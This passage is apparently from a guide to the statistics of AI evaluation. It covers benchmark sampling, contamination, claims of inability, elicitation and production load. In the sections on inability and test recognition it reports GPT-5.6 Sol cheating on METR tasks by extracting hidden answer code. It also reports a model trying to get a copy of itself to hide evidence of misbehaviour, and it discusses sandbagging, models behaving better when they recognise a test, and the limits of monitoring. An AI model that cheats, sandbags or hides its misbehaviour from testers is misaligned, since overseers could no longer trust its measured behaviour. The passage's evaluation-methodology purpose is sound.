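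This range is not a confidence interval. The office has no reason to consider one value within it more likely than another unless it knows something about how the assistant handles photographs. The range also treats the 82.3% as exact. Including the sampling error of about 3.3 points widens it to roughly 71% to 87%, and uncertainty in the traffic shares would widen it further.

Repeating the old test would not narrow the part of the range that comes from the photographs. Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for difficulty. If a model improves only within a stretch of the difficulty scale no wider than the largest gap between questions, then in the worst case no number of repeated runs will detect the improvement. Large gaps are common even in benchmarks of reasonable size. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, but one gap covers 16.5% of its difficulty range.

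A wide range may still be enough for a decision. If the office needs 70% accuracy overall, and the other estimates are sound, it doesn't have to test photographs for this purpose. If it needs 80%, the next test has to check whether the assistant gets at least 59% of the photographs right, because (80 − 74.1) / 10 = 0.59.

### The test's own questions and similar ones

The intervals for the office's strata describe generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions as well as the test's own. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) explains why benchmark accuracy, which covers only the test's own questions, needs a different calculation.

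Imagine two assistants that each got 30 of the 50 questions right. The first always gets the same 30 right and the same 20 wrong. Its accuracy on this benchmark is exactly 60%, and another run would give the same score, but its accuracy on new questions might be higher or lower. The second has a 60% chance of getting each question right on every run, so it might get 27 right on the next run and 34 on the one after.

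*Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula that separates these two sources of variation. Let μ be the average chance of success, σ² the variance of that chance from question to question, n the number of questions and k the number of runs per question. The variance of the score is

(μ − μ² − σ²)/nk + σ²/n.

The first term comes from inconsistent answers to the same question, and the second from differences in difficulty between questions. Only the first matters for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed. Both matter for generalized accuracy, but extra runs reduce only the first.

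For the first assistant, σ² = 0.24, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.24/50 = 0.0048. For the second assistant, σ² = 0 and the first term is 0.0048/k. With a single run, the total is 0.0048 for both, which gives a margin of about ±14 points. Ten runs of each question would cut the second assistant's margin to about ±4 points but leave the first assistant's margin for generalized accuracy unchanged. The office ran each question once, so it can't tell which kind of assistant it has.

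Counting repeated runs of the same task as separate questions would also be a mistake. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of 394 biological data-analysis tasks, runs each task three times and averages the results. It then calculates its intervals from the 394 averages instead of the 1,182 separate runs. It does the same within each stratum, using the number of tasks in that stratum.

Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models to separate the two sources of variation. A simple model of this kind assumes that

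log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − dᵢ,

where p is the system's chance of answering question i correctly, a is its ability and dᵢ is the question's difficulty. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution. The spread of the dᵢ describes how much questions differ, while the variation between repeated answers to the same question describes how inconsistent the system is. By estimating them together, an evaluator can work out how the system would do on other questions from that population.

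The researchers applied this method to 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's summary, the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the usual intervals are valid, but the mixed models gave narrower ones with similar central estimates. These narrower intervals depend on further assumptions about the data, and an evaluator can check only some of them.

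The method also revealed differences that an average would hide. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which covered simple tables of data and whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models did much better on some questions than on others, but tended to give consistent results when a question was repeated. On the logic task, results varied less between questions and more between repeated answers to the same question. A user might therefore learn which table questions to avoid, but would have more reason to ask a logic question several times.

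On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. So an evaluator shouldn't assume that "simple" and "complex" strata will separate easy questions from hard ones for an AI system, although they did in both languages in the office's test.

Arawjo points out that Keller and colleagues analyse only right-or-wrong results and acknowledge the limits of such methods on very small benchmarks. A mixed model could not make up for having only 50 complex Spanish questions.

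### How the questions were chosen

Generalized accuracy depends on which wider set the test questions represent, which depends on how the evaluator chose them. The cleanest method is to define the set and draw from it at random. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 7.0% used random sampling alone, while 12.3% used only data that was easily available. Many others used items chosen deliberately to cover a range of tasks, or filtered from a larger collection by fixed rules.

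The office's staff made up the questions themselves. People who know the rules well tend to mention every relevant fact, and they are more likely to think of memorable cases than ordinary ones. A confidence interval from such questions describes other questions the same staff might have invented. The office would do better to take past requests, remove personal details, sort them into strata and sample randomly from each. Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-sampled test can support a claim better than a larger one.

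### Questions that leak into training data

A model may answer a test question correctly because it saw the question and its answer during training. Evaluators call this contamination. It can make a model's accuracy on a benchmark much higher than its accuracy on questions it has not seen.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark with the official answers, none of which were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval benchmark, including a misspelling of "example".

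The researchers then recalculated each score with every reproduced item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and its rank among the four models fell from first to last. Two of the other models lost at most about 1.5 points, and the third lost 5.0.

The recalculated scores are minimums, and some are misleading on their own. ERNIE's score on HumanEval fell from 100% to 3.66%, or 6 problems out of 164. But those six were the only problems it hadn't reproduced, and it solved all of them. Nobody knows how many of the other 158 it could have solved without having seen the answers. Six correct answers out of six give a Wilson interval of 61% to 100%, and six problems are too few to support a more precise estimate.

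A model that reproduces no test items may still have trained on material that helped it answer them. The study counted only matches with the full question and answer, ignoring capitalization and spacing. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that even after a developer removes exact copies of test questions, the training data may contain paraphrases, partial solutions or synthetic examples based on them.

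Researchers can also look for contamination by changing the tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of 89 coding tasks, but 68.0% after researchers altered the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops could mean that the models had adapted to the original tasks or that the altered tasks are harder.

The office has never published its questions, so they are unlikely to be in any training data. A bigger risk is that the supplier used them to adjust the assistant before the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using separate questions for adjustments and for the final score, and suggests keeping 20% to 30% for the final score as a starting point. If the office kept a quarter of each stratum, it would have only 12 or 13 complex Spanish questions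 for the final score, so it should write more. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST's new testing programme uses datasets that model developers cannot access.

### How many strata to report

One objection to stratified results is that the strata can always be divided further. The office could divide complex Spanish questions by benefit, then by family size, then by the applicant's immigration status, and a critic could still name a group that it left out.

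More strata also make the results less reliable. If the office divided its 1,000 questions into 40 groups of 25, a group with 60% accuracy would have a 95% interval of about 41% to 77%. On average, two of the 40 intervals would not contain the group's true accuracy. If someone then looked for the worst group, its low score would probably be partly bad luck.

The office should therefore choose its strata before the test, according to how much each could affect its decision. The International Network recommends defining in advance what an evaluation measures, including any parts that need separate measurement, and agreeing on the plan before testing begins. A stratum can lower the overall average by no more than its share of requests. If questions about school uniform grants make up 1% of requests, failing all of them lowers the average by at most one percentage point, whereas failures on photographs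 could lower it by ten.

A rare type of question should still have its own stratum if mistakes are especially harmful or if the office could handle it differently. Suppose 1% of requests concern emergency payments for people about to lose their homes, and the office will let the assistant answer them only if it is at least 95% accurate. Even if the assistant made no mistakes, the office would need to test it on 73 of these questions before the lower end of the Wilson interval reached 95%. If that is too many, the office can send emergency requests to a caseworker and leave them out of the claim.

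If the office notices only after the test that the assistant seems to do badly on questions about students, it should report that it noticed this afterwards and write new questions about students to find out whether the pattern is real.

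## Claims that a model cannot or will not do something

The benefits office's assistant got 20 of its 50 complex Spanish questions wrong. It answered the other 30 correctly, so a manager would be wrong to conclude that it can't handle such questions, if "can't" means "never". Even if all 50 answers had been wrong, the office would know only that the assistant failed when asked in that way. Claims of inability matter much more when developers use them to argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot help design a new weapon or take over AI research.

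### What a failure shows

One sound success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but not that it succeeds often. A success is sound if the model did the task as intended, rather than making a lucky guess, repeating a leaked answer or exploiting a fault in the test.

A failure shows that the capability is absent only if three premises hold:

1. Elicitation was adequate, meaning that the evaluators worked hard enough to draw out the model's best performance.
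2. The tasks covered the ability, so that a model with the ability would succeed at them.
3. The model was trying to do the tasks as intended.

If the model had the ability and all three premises were true, it would have succeeded. So its failure proves that it lacks the ability or that at least one premise is false, but it doesn't show which.

A single setting can make the first premise fail. Someone who tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 only with the minimal scaffold and the lowest reasoning effort would have badly underestimated the model.

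The second can fail because the tasks are too easy. To find the limit of a model's ability, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model can't do. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in a well-known set of software tasks. The evaluators estimated that it could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, but their confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

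The third premise fails if the model refuses, cheats or deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, it has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row, because 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. A user who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success.

Claims of inability can still meet this standard, because a failure can be strong evidence without being proof. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model has some ability, and that the test would reveal the ability 60% of the time if the model had it. After a failure, the chance that the model has it is (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%. If the test would reveal the ability 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. The evaluator therefore has to argue that the test would probably have revealed the ability if the model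 had it.

### How evaluators draw out a model's abilities

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance on elicitation in July 2026. It defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities to measure them at a level that suits the evaluation's purpose. That level need not be the model's maximum. An office that wants to know how well an assistant will normally work should test it with the settings its staff will use. To support a claim that a model cannot do something, an evaluator needs to measure the model's abilities at close to their maximum.

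The guidance describes elicitation as a series of experiments. Evaluators first try two to five items by hand and read the model's responses. They then adjust the instructions, reasoning effort and other settings on a larger set of tuning questions, recording each change and its effect. Finally, they score the model on questions they had set aside. Reusing the tuning questions for the final score can make it too high, but weak elicitation is usually the more dangerous mistake for a claim of inability, because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

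Reading the failed attempts can reveal causes that have little to do with ability, such as misunderstood instructions, wrongly formatted answers or subtle refusals. Suppose the office finds that its assistant searched an English rule book with Spanish words and found nothing. Translating the search terms might fix many of the 20 wrong answers. The 60% would still be correct for the assistant as tested, but it would be a poor measure of what the underlying model can do.

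Evaluators sometimes know that they haven't done enough to elicit an ability. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), discusses a test of whether that model could time harmful actions strategically. Anthropic, the model's developer, reported that it had under-elicited the model enough to reduce its confidence in the result. Mowshowitz would assume that future models have the ability, which seems sensible when the only evidence against it is a weak test.

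However much elicitation evaluators do, they can't be sure that no better method exists. If the score is still rising when they run out of time or computing budget, they haven't found the limit. Users may also spend months on a problem that the evaluators worked on for a week. A claim of inability should therefore say how much effort went into the attempt, as in "two engineers could not get the assistant above 70% in ten days".

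### Deciding in advance what would count

An evaluator who sees a surprisingly high score can always decide that the test was too easy to mean much. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that makes this harder. The standard, developed with 23 experts, covers tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Its criteria include whether a report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. They also include whether the report states what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions before the test.

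The benefits office could apply the same rule after fixing its Spanish search. Before testing the assistant on 200 new complex questions, the office might write down that a score of 90% or more would show the assistant can handle such questions, and that a score below 70% would show it can't in this configuration. Any score in between would be inconclusive.

Some tests can support the conclusion that a model lacks a capability, but not that it has one. A model that fails basic chemistry questions despite good elicitation is unlikely to be able to design a new compound, but a model that passes them may also be unable to. Developers can use such tests to rule out danger while models are weak, but need harder tests once models pass them.

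A low score rules out a capability only if the assumptions about elicitation, tasks and effort hold. STREAM therefore also calls for developers to report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the elicitation methods. McCaslin and colleagues caution that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a developer could fully report a poor test.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

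METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours. A 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

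METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored such attempts.

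| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It needed to know whether Sol could have honestly solved the tasks it cheated on, and no scoring rule can determine this. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could never have solved those tasks honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it always could have. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the long tasks from which METR would have learned the most.

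METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the time horizon. From the scores and the trend, it inferred that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that those models could not fully automate AI research.

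This is a reasonable argument, because automating all of AI research is so much harder than the coding tasks that even large errors in the estimates might not matter. But it's weaker than a direct test, because a trend cannot rule out an unusually capable model. Readers also can't check OpenAI's scores, because METR doesn't list them in its post. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

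### Claude Opus 5.5 and the next threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

Treating a model as having a capability is partly a precaution. Anthropic can add safeguards without proving that the model would succeed in helping someone make a weapon, and it released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. If the company wrongly assumes that a capability is present, some legitimate users face unnecessary restrictions. Wrongly assuming that a capability is absent could be far worse, so the CB-2 finding needs stronger evidence.

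In the card's executive summary, Anthropic argues mainly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across Anthropic's tests, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

The second point strengthens the first considerably, because two models with similar average scores could fall on opposite sides of a threshold, but are less likely to if they share the weakness that kept the first model below it. The argument still depends on the verdict on Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that verdict, reports that Anthropic used both automated and human-run tests, and highlights its reliance on human-intensive ones. The most recent automated CB-2 test that the reviewers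 knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026.

Anthropic had made a similar argument about an earlier model. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 had not passed certain thresholds because Mythos had not passed them and Opus 5 was about as capable. He accepts this, provided Anthropic had confirmed that Opus 5 being cheaper and faster didn't change the answer. A series of such comparisons could also hide a large change, because each model may be only slightly better than the last. Anthropic can guard against this by regularly testing new models directly against the thresholds.

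The threshold has changed too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of the policy described CB-2 as assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new version requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. It made the change before it released Opus 5.5, so it didn't change the threshold after seeing that model's results. But readers comparing findings across several models should check that "not CB-2" means the same thing each time. The executive summary also doesn't state what result would have reversed the finding, which reports should include under STREAM. Tests of the model alone can't show how much it would help a person working in a laboratory.

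Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing its researchers, and that its internal measures did not show AI sustainably doubling the pace of development. It called the findings of external testing "consistent with this determination". One external tester, METR (2026), had ten business days of access and used five tasks. METR states that it did not intend to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its results can be consistent with Anthropic's finding without confirming it.

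METR later had much deeper access, including internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the 11-week investigation found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

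This doesn't quite refute the system card. METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If the overall pace doubled and AI caused between half and all of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.5 to 2. METR's estimates also describe October 2026 and include unreleased models. But they show how fragile the earlier finding was. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't settle the matter. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promises a company report on where it stands against its policy.

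### "Cannot" and "will not"

A model that refuses to write a threatening letter can almost certainly write letters. The refusal is evidence about the model's propensity (how likely it is to behave in a certain way), not its ability. To measure ability, evaluators have to remove the refusals or get around them.

Anthropic used a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. A low score from the ordinary model might have meant only that it had declined to take part. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

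Tests with the safeguards on are useful because they show what the system does for ordinary users. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only these results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. "Cannot" is a stronger claim than "will not", because removing safeguards doesn't give a model an ability it lacks, but a model that refuses a task may stop refusing after an attack or further training.

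Sandbagging makes it harder to tell whether a model cannot or will not do something, since a model that hides an ability may look like one that lacks it. Anthropic had an AI model review 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 for sandbagging and refusals. thezvi explains that Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag repeatedly without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. This assumption is plausible for a model that doesn't try to hide its reasoning but much less convincing for one that does, and thezvi doubts that it will keep holding as models improve.

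### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. For example, a model may notice that a company in a scenario has an implausible name or that somebody left a password in an oddly convenient place. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the evaluator will overestimate how well it behaves.

Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that it treats unrecognised tests exactly like real use. Let a be the share of tests it recognises, r the rate of misbehaviour across all tests, and b the rate in real use. Then

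r = (1 − a) × b, so b = r / (1 − a).

Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and misbehaves in other tests as often as it does in real use. If it misbehaves in 1% of all tests and recognises 20% of them, its rate of misbehaviour in real use is 1.25%. If it misbehaves in 1% of all tests but recognises 95% of them, the rate in real use is 20%. If it recognises every test, it will never misbehave in testing, so the evaluator learns nothing about the rate in real use.

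Evaluators rarely know how often a model recognises that it is being tested. They can count how often it mentions that it may be in a test, but the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Measurements can also disagree. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that Anthropic saw this model mention being tested more often than other recent models did, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. It also relied on a pilot in which its own staff used the model, and on test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. Both address the problem more directly than counting remarks, though the second depends on Anthropic being right about what the model can detect.

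METR saw substantial awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. METR also learned of incidents inside OpenAI, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR still found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less in tests, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

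The incidents that OpenAI catches reassure METR about OpenAI's monitoring, because each one is evidence that the monitoring can catch bad behaviour of that kind. A record with few or no incidents could mean that the model behaves well or that the monitoring misses its bad behaviour. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't distinguish these possibilities, and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to do so.

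Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from actual use. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports adding scenarios modelled on real incidents to its behaviour tests, but acknowledges that the tests still have limits. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on requests resembling its production traffic. thezvi's *GPT 5.5* reports that the model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than before, but was much less likely to invent tool results or present partial answers as complete. Even a realistic test can mislead if the scoring is wrong, and OpenAI suspected that errors in its detection method might explain some of the results.

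A test can also miss rare behaviour even when its requests are realistic. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 requests, a test on 10,000 typical requests has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. In a service that receives a million requests a day, the model would do it about ten times a day.

Suppose the benefits office wants to say that its assistant will not advise anyone to withdraw an application. It could replay 300 past requests, with personal details removed, and check the answers. If none contains such advice, the Wilson interval still allows a rate of up to 1.3% on similar requests. The office could say that the assistant gave no such advice in its answers to 300 past requests, and keep checking a sample of answers once staff are using it for real work.

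## Performance in production and under load

Once the benefits office puts its assistant into service, caseworkers will ask it questions that the office did not write, often many at once, and it will run on servers that the supplier operates and may change. A claim about production performance is about how well the assistant works under these conditions, with slow, cut-off and failed responses counted against it.

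Production results can differ from test results for several reasons:

- Real requests may be vaguer or harder than the test questions, or come in a different mix. Reweighting the strata corrects only for the mix.
- The provider may serve a different configuration from the one the office tested.
- Some limits matter only when many people use the system at once. Examples are queues, time-outs, caps on the length of an answer, and rate limits, which restrict how many requests a customer can send per minute.
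- The system may answer the same question differently each time.
- The model, the documents or the servers may change after the test.

### One model, many providers

Anyone with enough hardware can serve an openly available model, so customers can often choose between a dozen providers. Epoch AI tested several such models on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond through different providers, and its *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that every model's score depended on the provider. The biggest reported gap was for GLM-4.6. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, it scored around 80% through Together and Fireworks but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud.

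Much of the variation came from failed requests. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty answers or stopped before the agreed length. A few answers took longer than the ten-minute limit. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed.

Whether a failed request should count against a model depends on the claim. A refused request doesn't show how much chemistry a model knows, and Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it publishes a score. But a caseworker who gets no answer has not been helped, so a production score should count the failure. The caseworker's office couldn't assume its failure rate would match Epoch AI's, because rate limits depend on how fast a customer sends requests and on its contract.

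Performance also depends on how requests reach a provider. Fireworks did well when Epoch AI connected to it directly, but returned rate-limit errors and cut-off answers through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. With another model, OpenRouter failed to pass the reasoning effort setting to Amazon Bedrock correctly, so all three effort levels performed the same.

Scaffolds make a similar difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Those figures may be out of date, since Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and reports a major upgrade to its own scaffold in February 2026. Some other changes hardly matter, such as the different instructions and sampling settings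 that moved one model's GPQA-Diamond score between 74% and 80%, which is within the range expected by chance on so few questions.

The office can avoid most of these problems by testing the assistant through the same provider, route and settings that its staff will use. The test will then cover the right configuration as of that day.

### Three faults that evaluations missed

A provider can also change a configuration by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in its servers made Claude's answers worse for several weeks in August and September 2025.

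One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to that model. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers misrouted more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to the model. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server as before, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

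Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. This fault sometimes made the model drop the most probable next word, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together, and its size usually depends on how busy the server is, so a fault like this might never appear in a test on a quiet server. The fault was unintended, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand.

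Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a slightly degraded answer could still get full marks. The company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints eventually led to the investigation.

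A test could easily miss the first fault. Even if all of the affected 0.8% of requests had produced wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.8 points. A test with 1,000 questions, like the office's, has a margin of error of about two points either way. More questions would reduce the margin but wouldn't help if the test ran on servers without the fault. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

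### Queues and time limits

Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving the answer. The average can look fine while a minority of users wait far too long, so engineers also measure tail latency, the latency of the slowest requests, usually as a percentile. If the 95th percentile is 36 seconds, one request in twenty takes longer than that.

Load affects the tail much more than one might expect. Suppose a single server answers the office's requests in order and needs six seconds for each on average, so it can answer ten a minute. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and the time needed for each varies at random (both with exponential distributions). The chance that a request takes longer than t minutes, including its time in the queue, is then

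e^(−(μ − λ)t),

where μ is the number of requests the server can answer per minute and λ is the number that arrive. With μ = 10, this gives:

| Requests per minute | Average latency | 95th percentile | Share over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no queue | 6 seconds | 18 seconds | 0.7% |
| 2 | 7.5 seconds | 22 seconds | 1.8% |
| 5 | 12 seconds | 36 seconds | 8.2% |
| 8 | 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 36.8% |

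At five requests a minute, the server is idle half the time, yet one request in twelve takes more than 30 seconds. At eight requests a minute, more than a third take that long. Real AI servers process many requests together, so the office's figures would differ, but delays in any queue grow faster than the load as the system nears capacity. An evaluator who sends questions one at a time measures only the performance shown in the first row.

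A more accurate system can also be slower. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) describes an experiment with two ways of finding information for questions about industrial equipment. A single search took 9 to 20 seconds and scored 50% to 68%, while a method that searched repeatedly took 114 to 146 seconds and scored about 90%. The accuracy figures are rough because the experiment had only ten scenarios and comes from an unpublished project report. Still, the more accurate method would be too slow for a caseworker with an applicant on the phone and one minute to find an answer.

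For the office, goodput is the share of requests that the assistant answers correctly within the time limit. Engineers often define it as the number of answers per second that arrive in time, right or wrong, so a reader should check which definition a supplier uses.

### Time-outs in the benefits office

With the mix of questions in real requests, the office expects its assistant to be 82.3% accurate. Suppose that it sets a limit of 30 seconds and that 8% of requests time out at peak. Its peak goodput is then

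0.92 × 82.3% = 75.7%.

This calculation assumes that time-outs are equally common for every type of question, and that the assistant would have answered the timed-out questions as accurately as the rest. Complex questions probably take longer, so they may time out more often. They make up half of real requests, so if all the time-outs were on complex questions, 16% of complex questions would time out.

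| Questions | Accuracy without time-outs | Goodput if 8% of every type time out | Goodput if only complex questions time out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, in English | 96% | 88.3% | 96% |
| Complex, in English | 85% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Simple, in Spanish | 80% | 73.6% | 80% |
| Complex, in Spanish | 60% | 55.2% | 50.4% |
| All | 82.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% |

Total goodput rises slightly, because the assistant would have got many of the complex questions wrong anyway. But for people with complex questions in Spanish, the chance of a correct answer in time falls to about one in two. If every time-out fell on that group, total goodput would rise again, to 77.5%, while the group's goodput would fall to 36%. So the office needs to record time-outs by stratum as well as in total.

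Unless the office assumes something about which requests time out, it can say only that goodput is between 74.3% and 82.3%. Goodput is 74.3% if the assistant would have answered every timed-out question correctly, and 82.3% if it would have answered them all incorrectly.

Averaging over the day would hide most of the problem. If a quarter of requests arrive at peak and none time out at other times, goodput for the whole day is 80.7%. That figure is accurate for the day as a whole but overstates goodput for people who apply on Monday mornings.

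Retrying timed-out requests at peak load helps less than it would if timeouts were independent, because both attempts wait in the same queue and the retries make it longer. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of timing out, one retry would cut the failure rate to 0.64%.

A time-out and a wrong answer lower goodput equally. The office may prefer a time-out, because a caseworker who gets no answer can look up the rule but may not notice a wrong answer. The office should therefore report the shares of late, missing and wrong answers alongside goodput.

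### The same question asked again

The office asked each test question once, so it doesn't know whether two caseworkers with the same question would get the same answer. If the answers differ, two families in the same circumstances might receive different payments.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of variation in AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The Princeton team ran each task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The team also reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made tools fail.

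Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an earlier stage of this work, with 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The current version covers 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, and corrects a mistake in how the preprint calculated one metric. It groups twelve metrics under four properties.

| Property | What the metrics measure | Main finding |
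|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps, a similar order of steps and similar costs | Outcomes remain inconsistent; agents choose similar steps but vary the order |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Close to the maximum for faults and formats; varies widely for rewording |
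| Predictability (3) | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Better average confidence; mixed progress at recognising individual failures |
| Safety (2) | How often an agent breaks set rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

The metric for consistent outcomes differs most clearly from accuracy. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of the two 60%-accurate assistants described earlier, the one that always gets the same questions right has a consistency of 1, while the one with a 60% chance on every question has a consistency of 0.2² = 0.04. The office could have a caseworker handle the questions that the first assistant always gets wrong, but it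 can't do this for the second, which could get any question wrong.

Five runs per task are few for measuring consistency. For the second assistant, chance variation in p would raise the average measured consistency to about 0.23. The metric also has to be read together with accuracy, because an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent.

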